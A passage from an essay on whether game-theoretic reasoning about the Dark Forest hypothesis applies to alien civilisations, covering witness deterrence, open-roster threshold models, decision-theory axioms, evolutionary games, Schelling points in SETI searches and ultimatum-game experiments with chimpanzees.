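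The argument also depends on witnesses being willing to act. A witness that punishes an attacker may reveal itself to others, so it would rather someone else took the risk. Korhonen replies that an aggressor has shown its intentions and some of its capabilities, so attacking it is a different kind of risk from attacking a stranger. That seems right, but witnesses would still be tempted to leave the punishment to others. If each witness would lose half as much by punishing the aggressor as it would gain from the aggressor's destruction, the volunteer's dilemma formula gives about a 50 per cent chance that anyone acts when there are very many witnesses. A dominant power with a policy of punishing aggression might make the threat more dependable, but Korhonen's argument doesn't assume one.

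### Hiding without striking

If witnesses are dangerous, Liu's two pieces of advice conflict, because a civilisation that destroys its neighbour may reveal its own position. *The Dark Forest Rule* (Yu, 2015) reaches this conclusion and revises the rule to "the use of concealment to avoid unknown risks". Yu argues that a civilisation can never rule out that a more advanced one will notice its attack. A hunter who shoots a child in the forest may attract better hunters. On this view, a civilisation that discovers another should reduce its contact with the outside world and leave the other alone.

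This keeps the part of the Dark Forest argument that needs the weaker assumptions, but it depends on strikes being visible. An attacker would run much less risk if it could accelerate a rock from far away from home and wait until nobody could connect the rock to its home. Ou's simulation of inherited habits gives this some support. Striking on sight survived among non-hostile civilisations only when hostile ones were common (30 per cent of the population), strikes succeeded 95 per cent of the time, and nobody except the target could ever detect the attacker. In eleven of the twelve runs with those settings, between 15 and 85 per cent of the non-hostile civilisations were strikers at the end.

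### Does a living neighbour suggest restraint?

Jebari and Asker argue that finding one civilisation nearby would suggest there are many, since a close neighbour would be a remarkable coincidence if civilisations were very rare. These unobserved civilisations have evidently not wiped each other out, which Jebari and Asker take as evidence that something restrains attacks. Their argument does not depend on what the restraint is, which could be fear of witnesses, the difficulty of hitting anything across light years, or a shared custom.

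Two civilisations could reach this conclusion without communicating, since each is the other's neighbour. To escape the Hobbesian trap, each only needs to put the chance of being attacked below its threshold for striking, so neither has to be certain of peace.

Finding one other civilisation nearby is fairly strong evidence that there are many. If civilisations are thinly scattered, a neighbour within a given distance is about a thousand times as likely when they are a thousand times as common, so finding one favours a crowded galaxy over a sparse one by about that factor. The evidence would be much weaker if the neighbours were close for some special reason, such as a common origin.

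The step from many civilisations to restraint is harder to defend, because a galaxy full of hunters could also hold many civilisations that had survived by hiding. Whether finding a neighbour is evidence of restraint depends on how it was found. Suppose that half of all civilisations are detectable in a galaxy where something restrains attacks, but only one in twenty in a galaxy where hunters have driven most of them into hiding. If both galaxies contain equally many civilisations and seemed equally likely beforehand, finding a detectable neighbour raises the probability of restraint from 50 per cent to about 91 per cent. But if the telescope finds hidden and open civilisations equally well, the probability stays at 50 per cent. The objection is therefore stronger if the neighbour was trying to hide than if it was broadcasting.

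Even a broadcasting neighbour might be too young to have encountered a civilisation that attacks others. In Ou's simulation of civilisations that learn and reason, newcomers started out broadcasting because they had seen no violence, and typically only 13 per cent of them survived for a hundred steps. An observer there could easily see a neighbour broadcasting shortly before another civilisation destroyed it. A neighbour that had been conspicuous for ten thousand years would be far better evidence of restraint by others. Humanity's own survival adds little evidence, since its radio signals have been travelling for only about a century and a destroyed civilisation could not draw the inference.

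If the surviving civilizations survived because they hid, Jebari and Asker lose their reason for expecting a peaceful neighbour. Their advice against a pre-emptive attack might still be right because, as Yu argues, a visible strike could reveal the attacker to hunters elsewhere in the galaxy.

### How much can a civilisation conclude about parties it has not seen?

The arguments of Korhonen, Yu, and Jebari and Asker all rely on guesses about what unobserved parties would do. Dam asks how much a civilisation can work out without guessing. His model has an open roster, meaning no civilisation can know that its list of the others is complete. A civilisation that wants to survive as long as possible has located a neighbour and can strike it repeatedly until it is gone, collaborate with it, or do neither. Unobserved parties may attack the civilisation, strike the neighbour, or help the civilisation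 survive. Their actions may depend on what the civilisation chooses, but nothing it has observed shows how.

Suppose that one course is better than another if no unobserved party acts. Dam proves that it remains better in expectation, whatever else the civilisation believes, exactly when the probability of an unobserved party acting is at most

m / (m + a(n − 1)).

The model divides time into steps, each long enough for a nearby party to respond to what the civilisation has done. There are n steps after the first, where n is at least 2. The chance of surviving a step in which nobody attacks is a, which is less than 1 because civilisations may also die of other causes. The margin m is how many more steps the civilisation can expect to see with the better course than with the other, if no unobserved party acts.

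The term a(n − 1) comes from the worst case. In that case, an unobserved party kills the civilisation soon after it takes the course that looked better, but that party or another would have protected it almost perfectly if it had taken the alternative. Both courses give the same chance of reaching the first two steps. In each of the next n − 1 steps, the civilisation's chance of being alive is close to a with the alternative and close to zero with the course it took. If w is the probability that an unobserved party acts, the expected advantage of the course that looked better could therefore be as low as (1 − w)m − wa(n − 1), which is positive only if w is below the threshold.

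Dam's main example, a neighbour that is certain to attack, is the one most favourable to striking. The example has three steps, and the neighbour first attacks in the second. The civilisation has a 0.9 chance of surviving a quiet step. Each attack by the neighbour kills it with probability 0.99, and its own strike destroys the neighbour with probability 0.9. Whether or not it strikes, the civilisation is certain to be alive at the start of the first step and has a 0.9 chance of being alive at the start of the second. If it has done nothing, its chance of reaching the third is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01, or about 0.01. If it has struck, the neighbour is probably gone, and the chance is about 0.73. Adding up these chances gives 1.91 expected steps for doing nothing and 2.63 for striking.

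The margin m is therefore about 0.722, and a(n − 1) is 0.9, so the threshold is 0.722/1.622, or about 0.445. If a civilisation puts the chance of an unobserved party acting above 44.5 per cent, it cannot justify a strike by what it knows about its neighbour alone, even if that neighbour is certain to attack.

The threshold is 0.398 over six later steps but only 0.039 over two hundred. The margin levels off at about 7.3 steps, because a civilisation with a 0.9 chance of surviving each step will not live long even in peace. The possible benefit of a protector keeps growing, and reaches 179.1 steps over the two hundred. The fall in the threshold depends on protectors that can make survival almost certain. If unobserved parties never help, the threshold over two hundred steps is 0.474. If they can help only enough to raise the chance of surviving a step to 0.95, Dam's formula gives a threshold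 of about 0.30 over long periods.

The threshold also depends on distance. Over six later steps, it rises from 0.398 to 0.768 if no unobserved party is close enough for its response to arrive before the fifth step. A civilisation that had searched its surroundings well could reasonably think this likely. Dam argues that it could not be certain, because any search could miss a party.

### Striking one neighbour to avoid another

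An unseen party might punish a strike or ignore it. Dam shows that a strike can also divert a stronger attacker, even if the civilisation poses no threat to that attacker.

Striking a harmless neighbour can help a civilisation survive if the strike reveals it to a weak enemy whose attack makes a stronger enemy choose another target. Suppose that two hostile parties are nearby and each can attack only once. The strong one has already found the civilisation, and its attack would succeed with probability 0.99. The weak one, whose attack would succeed with probability 0.1, will find the civilisation only if it strikes its neighbour. The weak party would then attack at once, just before the strong party's attack could arrive. The strong party's attack would therefore have a lower expected value, because the civilisation might already be dead. That value is 0.891 if the civilisation does nothing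 and 0.803 if it strikes, while attacking somebody else is worth 0.847, so the strong party goes elsewhere after a strike. On average, the civilisation is alive at the start of 4.87 of seven steps if it strikes, compared with 1.97 if it does nothing.

This happens only if the value of the strong party's other target lies between 0.803 and 0.891 and the strong party knows enough to predict the weak one's attack, so it is probably rare. Still, it shows that the danger of witnesses does not by itself justify a general rule of restraint, because being noticed by one more enemy can sometimes make a civilisation safer.

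### What follows from an open roster

Dam's result doesn't show which course is best. Without further assumptions, the threshold is below one half for striking, collaborating and doing neither, so an argument for leaving the neighbour alone that considers only the neighbour has the same weakness as an argument for killing it. Passing the threshold means that some belief about the unobserved parties would favour another course. The favoured course may still be right, because the civilisation may have good reasons to reject that belief. In the example of the certain attacker, striking is still better if the unobserved parties would act the same way whatever the civilisation did and would not help it. The result doesn't apply to a civilisation that knows every course but one would destroy it.

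Collaboration gains the most from ruling out help by unobserved parties. If the partner returns cooperation and otherwise does nothing, the threshold for collaborating rather than neither collaborating nor striking rises from 0.459 to 0.85 over sixty later steps. The threshold for striking always stays below one half if a response could arrive in the next step.

Dam uses the same analysis to classify the sixteen treatments of the problem. What a civilisation can know about its choice depends on what unobserved parties can do in a model. The table assumes that these parties give no help.

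| What unobserved parties may do | Examples | When a civilisation can know that one course is at least as good as another |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because there are none | Kuusela and Roy's simulations; Tan's two-party model | When it knows enough about its neighbour |
| Attack, whatever the civilisation does | Navarro and Pereau's world-killer game | When the course is at least as good over every period up to the full length considered, even if somebody else destroys the neighbour |
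| Respond to what the civilisation does | Korhonen; Yu | By the same test, but only over periods too short for a response to arrive |

The ten treatments that assume a known set of players belong entirely in the top row. Their theorems are correct for the games they describe, but they do not establish what a civilisation should do if there may be players it does not know about. Jebari and Asker's argument could belong in either of the other rows, because they do not say what restrains the unobserved civilisations. Dam did not choose the sixteen treatments systematically, so the count does not show how common the assumption is in the wider literature on conflict.

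### When a Dark Forest forms

Besides the two-party model, Tan built a simulation with many civilisations, described in *When Does a Dark Forest Emerge?* (2026). Civilisations enter and leave a bounded galaxy, hold uncertain beliefs about each other and decide whether to attack. Dam reports that Tan concludes the Dark Forest is "a conditional, endogenous phase rather than a universal equilibrium". This means it is one of several states a galaxy can be in, and whether a galaxy enters it depends partly on what its civilisations have done.

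Witnesses in Tan's model have a different effect from the one Korhonen expects. Tan built in a rule that makes civilisations more hostile when they see an attack nearby. Attackers consider that their target may retaliate if the attack fails, but not how observers might respond, so witnesses in this model can spread hostility but do not deter attacks. In Ou's simulation of reasoning civilisations, attackers do consider the risk of exposure. When each strike had a 60 per cent chance of exposing the attacker to everyone else, non-hostile civilisations struck 14 per cent of those they found, compared with 36 per cent under the standard settings.

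## Which parts of game theory would hold for any intelligent species?

Witnesses spread hostility in Tan's simulation and discourage strikes in Ou's because of how the modellers decided their civilisations would react, not because of any theorem. A real civilisation might react differently. Even Nash's theorem has premises about the players that an unknown species might not satisfy.

### What a payoff requires

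Most calculations about civilisations in conflict multiply payoffs by probabilities, so they use the sizes of the payoffs as well as their order. Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out when this makes sense, in a theorem about gambles such as an even chance of peace or war. As Demski explains in a summary for the Alignment Forum, a player whose preferences meet four conditions chooses as if it had given every outcome a number and picked the gamble with the highest average.

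| Condition | What it requires | How a mind could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two gambles, the player prefers one or is indifferent | It has no view on whether losing its history is worse than losing its home planet |
| Transitivity | A player that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C | Different parts of it decide different comparisons |
| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | It refuses any extra risk of extinction, whatever it might gain |
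| Independence | A player that prefers A to B still does so when the same chance of a third outcome is mixed into both | It values certainty for its own sake, as many people do |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* reports that many philosophers do not think a rational player needs complete preferences, since it can be consistent in the judgements it has without having a judgement about everything. Most decision theorists ask only that the player could fill the gaps without breaking the other conditions of rationality. But a player with gaps may have no best reply. In the assurance game with payoffs of 10, 8, 2 and −20, attacking became the better choice once the chance of being attacked passed about 8 per cent, or about 1 per cent with −200 in place of −20. If a civilisation puts that chance at 5 per cent but has no settled view of how bad the worst outcome is between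 −20 and −200, neither attacking nor holding back is clearly better.

Continuity matters because a strict reading of Liu's survival axiom can violate it. Suppose a civilisation can hide in a comfortable place or a bleak one. A hunter has time to search only one, and is equally keen to find the civilisation in either. If the hider scores 101 for surviving in comfort, 100 for surviving in the bleak place and 0 for being found, the game has an equilibrium in which the hunter searches the comfortable place with probability 101/201, which leaves the hider indifferent, and the hider chooses each place half the time.

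Now suppose the hider cares about comfort only when both places are equally safe. If the hunter is more likely to search the comfortable place, the hider always goes to the bleak one, and the hunter should then always search there. Otherwise the hider always goes to the comfortable place, and the hunter should then always search that one. So the game has no Nash equilibrium, even if the players can choose at random. This doesn't contradict Nash's theorem, which assumes that ordinary numbers can represent the players' preferences. Ou's enormous but finite loss for extinction avoids this problem, but a civilisation with such a payoff will accept a small enough risk of extinction in return for something else.

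Even when all four conditions hold, the sizes of the payoffs depend on the player's willingness to take risks, which *SETI From the Perspective of Intercivilizational Politics* identifies as the missing information about extraterrestrials. In the same assurance game, civilisations that rank the four outcomes in the same order can still differ on when to attack. One that scores an easy victory at 8 would give up a certain victory for a chance of peace only if the risk of being attacked while unprepared were less than 1 in 15. A more cautious civilisation that required a risk below 1 in 100 would score victory at 9.7, and should attack once it puts the chance of being attacked above about 1.3 per cent. A bolder one that tolerated a risk of 1 in 5 would score victory at 4, and should hold back until that chance passed 21 per cent.

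### Evolution without calculation

Some of game theory doesn't require preferences. In evolutionary game theory, a payoff is a change in the number of offspring, and natural selection takes the place of reasoning. An evolutionarily stable strategy is a behaviour that, once common, no rare alternative can displace. John Maynard Smith introduced the term in 1972, and he and George Price applied the idea to animal fights in a 1973 paper. Maynard Smith credited Price with the idea, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Evolutionary Game Theory*.

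The hawk–dove game is a well-known example from evolutionary game theory. Two animals of the same species want the same prize. A hawk fights until it wins or is injured, while a dove makes a display and retreats if the other attacks. Memorial University's *Evolutionary Game Theory* values the prize at 2 and an injury at −10. Two hawks each have an even chance of winning or being injured, so each gets (2 − 10)/2 = −4 on average. Two doves get 1 each.

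| | The other is a hawk | The other is a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −4 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

A single hawk among doves gets 2 from each contest while the doves get 1 against each other, so hawks spread. A single dove among hawks gets 0, which is better than the −4 that hawks get against each other, so doves spread as well. If the share of hawks is h, a hawk's average payoff is 2 − 6h and a dove's is 1 − h. These are equal when h is one fifth, and selection brings the share back if it moves away from that point. Every animal then averages 0.8, although a population of only doves would average 1.

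A species in which each animal plays hawk one time in five would also be stable. Any mutant does as well against these animals as they do against each other, so stability depends on how each type does against the mutant. The usual animal averages −0.8 against a pure hawk, while two pure hawks get −4 each. It averages 1.2 against a pure dove, while two doves get 1 each. In both cases, the mutant does worse than the usual animal once mutants start meeting each other. If an injury reduced the payoff by only 1, two hawks would get 0.5 each, hawks would do better than doves against both types, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. So how much aggression evolves depends on the harm from fighting compared with the value of the prize.

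This reasoning should hold wherever creatures vary, inherit their differences and reproduce at different rates as a result. It applies less well to contact between civilisations. According to Memorial University, the hawk–dove game does not model competition between two species. Selection also needs many contests and generations, and two civilisations may meet only once. Evolutionary game theory can help explain the temperament a species acquires on its home planet, but that temperament might be poorly suited to meeting other civilisations.

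In *Extraterrestrial Evolutionary Psychology* (Cato Unbound, 2014), the anthropologist Jerome Barkow imagines a species whose intelligence evolved through competition with another intelligent species. It might feel automatic hostility to any other intelligent species and regard peace with aliens as insanity. The mathematics of game theory would be the same for this species, but it would place little value on peace.

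### What evolution might repeat elsewhere

The zoologist Arik Kershenbaum describes game theory as "a simple technique, applicable on any planet" in his 2020 book *The Zoologist's Guide to the Galaxy*, as quoted in a review of the same name by the bookseller NHBS. He also calls it "ruthlessly inevitable" in a chapter on artificial life that can plan its own development. His confidence comes from his view of natural selection. In Nautilus' *Life Beyond Human Has to Play by the Rules* (2021), he argues that complex life must have built up its complexity somehow, and that natural selection is the only serious scientific explanation.

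Kershenbaum supports this with convergent evolution, in which unrelated lineages arrive at similar solutions. Flight evolved separately in insects, birds, bats and pterosaurs, and all four have wings because there are few ways to fly. An excerpt from the book in Literary Hub makes a similar case about minds. Chimpanzees and New Caledonian crows both make tools, although their last common ancestor lived 320 million years ago and most of its other descendants don't make them. He also thinks that any intelligent animal must be able to learn what results its actions have. If he is right, aliens could reach an equilibrium by trial and error without any theory, though only in games they play many times.

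Cooperation between two organisms is a safe prediction only where each serves its own interests best by cooperating. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Extraterrestrial Life May Not Seem Entirely Alien* (2021), Kershenbaum makes the broader claim that two organisms on any planet will cooperate if both benefit. The prisoner's dilemma is a counterexample, because both players would benefit from cooperating but each does better by defecting.

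Todd and Miller (2017), in *The Evolutionary Psychology of Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, also expect intelligent species to share habits of thought. Food, water and mates tend to come in patches wherever life evolves, so animals must decide when to leave one patch and look for another. The best rule is to leave when the current patch yields less than the average from moving on, including travel. Animals approximate this rule with shortcuts, such as giving up after a certain time without success. In a computer task where people moved between ponds to catch fish, this kind of shortcut gave nearly optimal results. Todd and Miller think evolution reuses such mechanisms for finding partners and ideas.

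Todd and Miller's account supports game theory only as a rough guide to evolved minds. A creature only has to do better than its rivals, so selection favours quick rules over perfect calculation, and those rules can fail in situations the creature's ancestors never faced. For example, sharing food leaves less for each animal, but an idea can keep its value when shared. A species that thinks about ideas as its ancestors thought about food may hoard them, and so see a contest where both sides could gain. Todd and Miller limit their argument to naturally evolved minds because engineered minds might not follow these patterns. They also conclude that humanity should not yet send messages into space, since a weak signal from a young species would reveal a habitable planet with few defences.

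Lane derives his predictions from goals instead of evolution, so they are meant to cover artificial minds too. He argues that moving materials between stars would take more resources than producing them at home, and that civilisations would do better to seek information from each other. Even a backward planet could provide some. Velcro exists because burrs stuck to an inventor's clothes, and a planet without hooked seeds might never have produced it. Lane therefore expects an advanced civilisation to watch its neighbours in secret and destroy them only when the danger they pose outweighs what it can learn from them.

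By this account, a living neighbour has some value, and a civilisation may prefer peace to conquest for a long time. Lane also expects very long-lived societies to care so much about the distant future that a threat a million years away might worry them as much as a threat a century away worries humans. In Ou's formula for repeated contact, the same patience makes peace easier to keep. Lane doubts that retaliation could keep the peace in practice, because the two sides might misread each other's actions and would have to reveal their locations. The shared goals of survival and resources are not enough to determine which of these effects is stronger.

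*Alien Axiology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, also starts from convergent evolution but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It argues that intelligent species become more cooperative as they spread, and that they would restrain themselves because a civilisation that exploits weaker ones invites a stronger one to do the same to it. The essay calls this restraint a Nash equilibrium, but that would be true only if the stronger civilisation knew how the weaker one had behaved and treated it accordingly, since otherwise good conduct would bring no protection.

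The essay's own example also shows that similar values are not enough to prevent an attack. In it, aliens with largely human values promise not to harm humanity, then kill billions because they expect humans to prevent them from keeping thousands of future promises. The essay calls their reasoning mistaken and adds that a species too foolish to cooperate would not keep winning wars against cleverer opponents. But such a species may need to win only once, by striking first, and a civilisation could be poor at ethics and still have much better weapons.

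### Relatives, copies and divided civilisations

Kershenbaum is less sure that cooperation between relatives is universal. Much cooperation on Earth is of this kind, because a gene that makes an animal help its siblings also helps copies of itself. He told Quanta Magazine that nobody knows what serves as genes in aliens, so they may be related, and therefore social, in completely different ways.

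Relatedness can change the game even if the material payoffs stay the same. In one prisoner's dilemma, mutual restraint brings each player 3, mutual attack brings each 1, and an attack on a peaceful player brings the attacker 5 and the victim 0. Each player then adds the other's payoff, multiplied by a weight, to its own.

| Weight on the other's result | R | T | S | P | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
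| 0, as between selfish strangers | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 | Attack, whatever the other does |
| ½, the relatedness of human siblings | 4.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | Attack a peaceful player, but hold back against an attacker |
| 1, the relatedness of clones | 6 | 5 | 5 | 2 | Hold back, whatever the other does |

The middle row has the same order of payoffs as hawk–dove. A species of clones might therefore have little experience of the prisoner's dilemma among its own members. That would not necessarily make it kind to strangers, since it could still give no weight to their payoffs.

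Players that are exact copies of each other raise a different difficulty, even if each cares only about itself. Suppose that two copies of one mind play this prisoner's dilemma with the same information, and that neither can observe or influence the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* distinguishes two accounts of how a player should assess its options, and they disagree here. Evidential decision theory asks how likely each result is, given the choice. A copy that holds back has good evidence that the other will hold back too, so it should compare 3 with 1 and show restraint. Causal decision theory asks what the choice would bring about. It cannot change what the other copy does, so attack is better in either case. Human philosophers still disagree about this, and a species that often made copies of its minds might find the evidential answer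 obvious. (If the players are programs that can read each other's code, they have still other options.)

At the other extreme, a civilisation may be too divided to count as one player. Imagine that three institutions vote on whether to hide from a neighbour, contact it or strike it:

| Institution | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hide | Contact | Strike |
| B | Contact | Strike | Hide |
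| C | Strike | Hide | Contact |

Two of the three institutions prefer hiding to contact, two prefer contact to striking, and two prefer striking to hiding. Each institution's preferences are consistent, but the civilisation's majority preferences form a cycle, which violates transitivity. What it does may depend on which options it votes on first. Lane replies to worries about internal division that a civilisation only needs to be able to respond as a single entity, but it could do that after each vote and still have no stable payoffs.

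*SETI From the Perspective of Intercivilizational Politics* treats the lack of detected alien signals partly as a collective action problem, because the members of a society must agree to pay for a search or a message. It also finds that this view eases some fears about contact. A society's many institutions might well restrain each other, but if any one of them controlled a suitable weapon, a neighbouring civilization would have to worry about the most aggressive one.

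### More than one idea of rational play

Aliens with consistent preferences might prove the same theorems as human mathematicians and still disagree about what a rational player should do, because they might use a different solution concept, which is a rule for picking out the reasonable outcomes of a game. The most familiar solution concept, Nash equilibrium, gives some odd results. In one game, two players each secretly write down a number from 0 to 100. The player with the lower number receives that amount and the other receives nothing, and if they tie, neither receives anything. In a Nash equilibrium of this game, neither player receives more than 1, although each would average more than 16 if both chose their numbers uniformly at random.

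The only Nash equilibrium is for both players to write 0, because if either number were higher, at least one player could gain by changing its own. But a player that writes 0 always gets nothing, while a player that writes 50 can do no worse and may get 50. If the rules allow only whole numbers, both players writing 1 is also an equilibrium, and no other number is always at least as good as 1. However, the players still tie and get nothing. A species could understand all this and decide that equilibrium is a poor guide to playing this game.

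Differences of this kind could affect deterrence. Suppose a civilisation gets 0 for leaving a neighbour alone, 1 for a strike that goes unanswered and −10 for a strike that the survivors answer. The survivors get −10 if they do nothing and −11 if they spend their remaining resources on revenge. In one Nash equilibrium, the civilisation strikes and the survivors do nothing. In another, the civilisation leaves its neighbour alone because the neighbour would take revenge. The neighbour loses nothing by making the threat, since it never has to carry it out.

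In 1965 Reinhard Selten proposed rejecting equilibria that depend on threats a player would not want to carry out when the time came. Under his rule, the attacker strikes because the survivors would not want to retaliate. A species that considered it rational to carry out a costly threat would expect peace from the same payoffs. A species that had evolved to enjoy revenge would also expect peace, but so would anyone applying Selten's rule, because enjoying revenge changes the survivors' payoffs. Whether the deterrence Korhonen describes would work therefore depends partly on what the players consider rational.

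### Meeting without a message

Equilibrium selection depends even more on the particular players. Suppose that two civilisations want to communicate and each must choose one of a hundred radio frequencies. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they choose the same frequency and 0 otherwise. All hundred matching pairs are Nash equilibria with the same payoffs. Two players choosing at random will match only 1 per cent of the time. To do better, they need something outside the payoffs that makes one frequency stand out to both.

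Schelling's focal points depend on shared culture. *Planck Frequencies as Schelling Points in SETI* (Wright, 2020) describes an American television programme that tried out Schelling's city puzzle in New York in 2006. The players found each other within hours, at the Empire State Building and in Times Square. They all knew the city's landmarks and the importance of noon, but there is very little that humans can be sure they share with an alien species.

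Physics is the obvious substitute for culture. Max Planck called the units he built from constants of nature "natural" because he thought they would keep their meaning for non-human cultures. Wright multiplies the Planck energy by powers of the fine-structure constant, about 1/137, to derive a series of frequencies, including a radio frequency of 26.16 gigahertz. But he found that the frequencies depend on human habits. Physicists often write Planck's constant divided by 2π where astronomers use it undivided, and the unit of charge could be the electron's or the smaller charge of a quark.

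The idea of focal points itself may be easier to share. *Exoplanets and SETI* notes that Soviet researchers proposed "mutual" search strategies, apparently without knowing of Schelling's work. But they were human, like Schelling, and were working on the same problem.

*A Technosignature Survey Of The Anti-Solar Point* (Gerrard and Sheikh, 2026) describes a search with the Allen Telescope Array in California that is now putting such a guess into practice. Observers close to the plane of Earth's orbit could see Earth pass in front of the Sun once a year. Human astronomers find many planets from the slight dimming that such a transit causes, and aliens might find Earth the same way. If they wanted to send a signal, the middle of the transit would be a natural time to do it. They would then be directly opposite the Sun in Earth's sky, so the telescope follows that point through the year.

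The plan works only if the senders share many of our ideas. They must look for planets where water could be liquid, use transits to find them, want to make contact, and regard the middle of a transit as the obvious time to signal. They must also choose a radio frequency between 2.36 and 3.70 gigahertz. *A Large-Scale Technosignature Survey of the Anti-Solar Point* (Sheikh, Hort and colleagues, 2026) adds that the senders would have to correct for the time light takes to reach Earth, so they would need to know the distance accurately. Finally, they must live in the band of sky from which Earth's transits are visible, which is about half a degree wide and covers roughly 0.5 per cent of the sky.

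Gough (2026), in *Game Theory Helps SETI Search for Alien Civilizations*, considers it almost certain that another civilisation would use the transit method. The researchers are more careful: Gerrard and Sheikh acknowledge that their argument "hinges on using humankind as a point of reference", and Sheikh and colleagues point out that a more advanced civilisation might not need transits. Searching is still reasonable, because a wrong guess wastes only telescope time and earlier surveys would almost certainly have missed a signal timed to transits. Two of the largest radio searches probably spent about 0.0004 per cent of their time pointing in the right direction at the right moment.

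Pilot observations on three nights in 2023 found nothing. By September 2026, the main survey had covered about 12 per cent of its planned positions. The results examined so far include 25 signals that appeared when the telescope pointed opposite the Sun but not in a comparison beam nearby. These signals do not yet count as detections, and the researchers plan to observe the ten positions they came from again. A confirmed signal would be striking evidence that another species had reasoned as humans do. Finding no signal would be much harder to interpret, since that band of sky may be uninhabited, or its inhabitants may not transmit or may think a different moment is the obvious one for transmitting.

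Two civilisations in an assurance game also have to guess which equilibrium the other expects, and a wrong guess can be fatal. Physics may lead both to the same frequency or date, but it is hard to think of a physical fact that would make mutual restraint more obvious than mutual attack.

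## Do other animals and other human societies play as the theory predicts?

If physics gives no reason to expect peace or war from strangers, a species that expects either probably does so because of its own history. Critics of the Dark Forest argument suspect that its defenders base their expectation on human history. Nobody can test this idea on aliens, but researchers have had chimpanzees, monkeys, pigeons and people from very different societies play some of the same games, and have run one such game with yeast.

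If two species play the same game differently, they may want different things. That would not contradict any theorem, but it would matter for the Dark Forest argument, which depends on guesses about what unknown species want.

### Dividing a prize

In the ultimatum game, one player (the proposer) suggests how to divide a prize, and the other (the responder) accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. Many divisions can be Nash equilibria. For example, if the responder would refuse anything below 40 per cent, the proposer does best to offer 40. But Selten's rule excludes threats a player would not want to carry out. Under that rule, a responder who cares only about its own share accepts any positive amount, and the proposer offers as little as possible.

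People rarely play this way. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues report in *‘Economic Man’ in Cross-cultural Perspective* (2005) that students offer 40 to 45 per cent on average, that their most common offer is half, and that they refuse offers of 20 per cent about half the time. Raising the prize to as much as three months' income makes little difference.

People can refuse small offers without reasoning badly. In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed that people dislike getting less than others. Suppose a responder values a share s of the prize at s − α(1 − 2s), where 1 − 2s is the gap between the proposer's share and the responder's, and α is how much the responder dislikes that gap. The responder should then refuse any share below α/(1 + 2α), which is 20 per cent if α is one third. With these payoffs, refusing a small offer is no longer an empty threat, so Selten's rule predicts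 larger offers. The students' behaviour therefore contradicts the assumption that people want only money, but not the theory of equilibrium.

Jensen, Call and Tomasello (2007), in *Chimpanzees Are Rational Maximizers in an Ultimatum Game*, gave a simplified version of the game to eleven chimpanzees in Leipzig. Two sliding trays each held one dish of raisins for the proposer and one for the responder. The proposer pulled one tray halfway towards the cages, and the responder could then pull it the rest of the way. If the responder didn't do so within a minute, the experimenter took the food away. One tray always offered eight raisins to the proposer and two to the responder (8/2), while the split on the other tray varied. The last column of the table gives results from people who played the same four games in an earlier experiment by Armin Falk, Fehr and Urs Fischbacher.

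| The other tray (proposer/responder) | Chimpanzee proposers choosing 8/2 | Chimpanzees refusing 8/2 | People refusing 8/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5/5 | 75% | 5% | 44% |
| 2/8 | 87% | 7% | 27% |
| 8/2 | 100% | 11% | 18% |
| 10/0 | 54% | 14% | 9% |

People refused the same two-tenths share far more often when the proposer could have divided the prize equally. They evidently judged the proposer's intentions, which the formula with α leaves out, as well as the amounts. The chimpanzees accepted nearly every offer, and the small differences between their refusal rates were not statistically significant. The responders showed signs of anger in fewer than 2 per cent of trials, although the same animals had thrown tantrums or made displays 40 per cent of the time in a study where they had food taken from them.

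In *Chimpanzees Play the Ultimatum Game* (2013), Proctor, Williamson and colleagues doubted that the Leipzig chimpanzees had understood the task. A chimpanzee could refuse only by sitting still in front of food, which is hard for chimpanzees. People also accepted most offers when other researchers made them wait one minute to refuse an offer face to face. Proctor and colleagues therefore used tokens. The proposer chose between two tokens. One was worth three pieces of banana for each animal, and the other was worth five for the proposer and one for its partner. The proposer passed the chosen token to the partner, who could exchange it with the experimenter for the food.

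Six chimpanzees took part, in four pairings. The proposers chose the token for an equal split at most 17 per cent of the time in a preliminary test with a passive partner, but between 58 and 92 per cent of the time when they needed the partner's cooperation. Children between two and seven also chose the equal split more often when a partner had to cooperate.

No chimpanzee or child ever refused an offer, so a proposer who kept choosing the selfish token would have lost nothing. The chimpanzees may still have feared a refusal. One responder spat water at her proposer three times and twice hit the mesh between them. But the preliminary test also differed in another way, since the proposer gave its token directly to the experimenter. With four pairings, it is hard to say what made the difference. The experiment is evidence that chimpanzees adjust to a partner who has some control, but it does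 not show that they would give up food to punish an unfair partner.

Proctor and colleagues also object that the Leipzig chimpanzees accepted 56 per cent of offers that gave them nothing, which they say a rational maximiser would not do. But a responder gets nothing whether it accepts or refuses such an offer, so a purely selfish animal has no reason to prefer either, unless pulling the tray is tiring. According to National Geographic, the dispute reflects a growing divide among scientists who study chimpanzees.

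Later work helps explain the disagreement by showing how an ape can make a fair offer without caring about fairness. In *Chimpanzees and bonobos use social leverage in an ultimatum game*, Sánchez-Amaro and Rossano (2021) sometimes gave the responder a reward that it could take instead of the offer, leaving the proposer with nothing. In one condition, the proposer could keep five pieces of food and give one, or split them three and three, while the responder's alternative was worth two. A selfish responder should refuse one piece and take the two, so a selfish proposer should offer three. The apes moved in this direction, with responders using the alternative to reject unequal offers and proposers tending to be more generous when it was available. In *Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game*, Sánchez-Amaro, Maurits and Haun (2024) found that chimpanzees also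 raised their offers over time when two proposers competed for one responder.

If this is right, chimpanzees behave more like the selfish player of economics textbooks than people do, at least when the prize is food. They seem to lack the human willingness to give up a reward for the sake of fairness. This partly supports critics who say that human habits are a poor guide to other minds, though perhaps not in the direction they would expect.

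### Competing for every point

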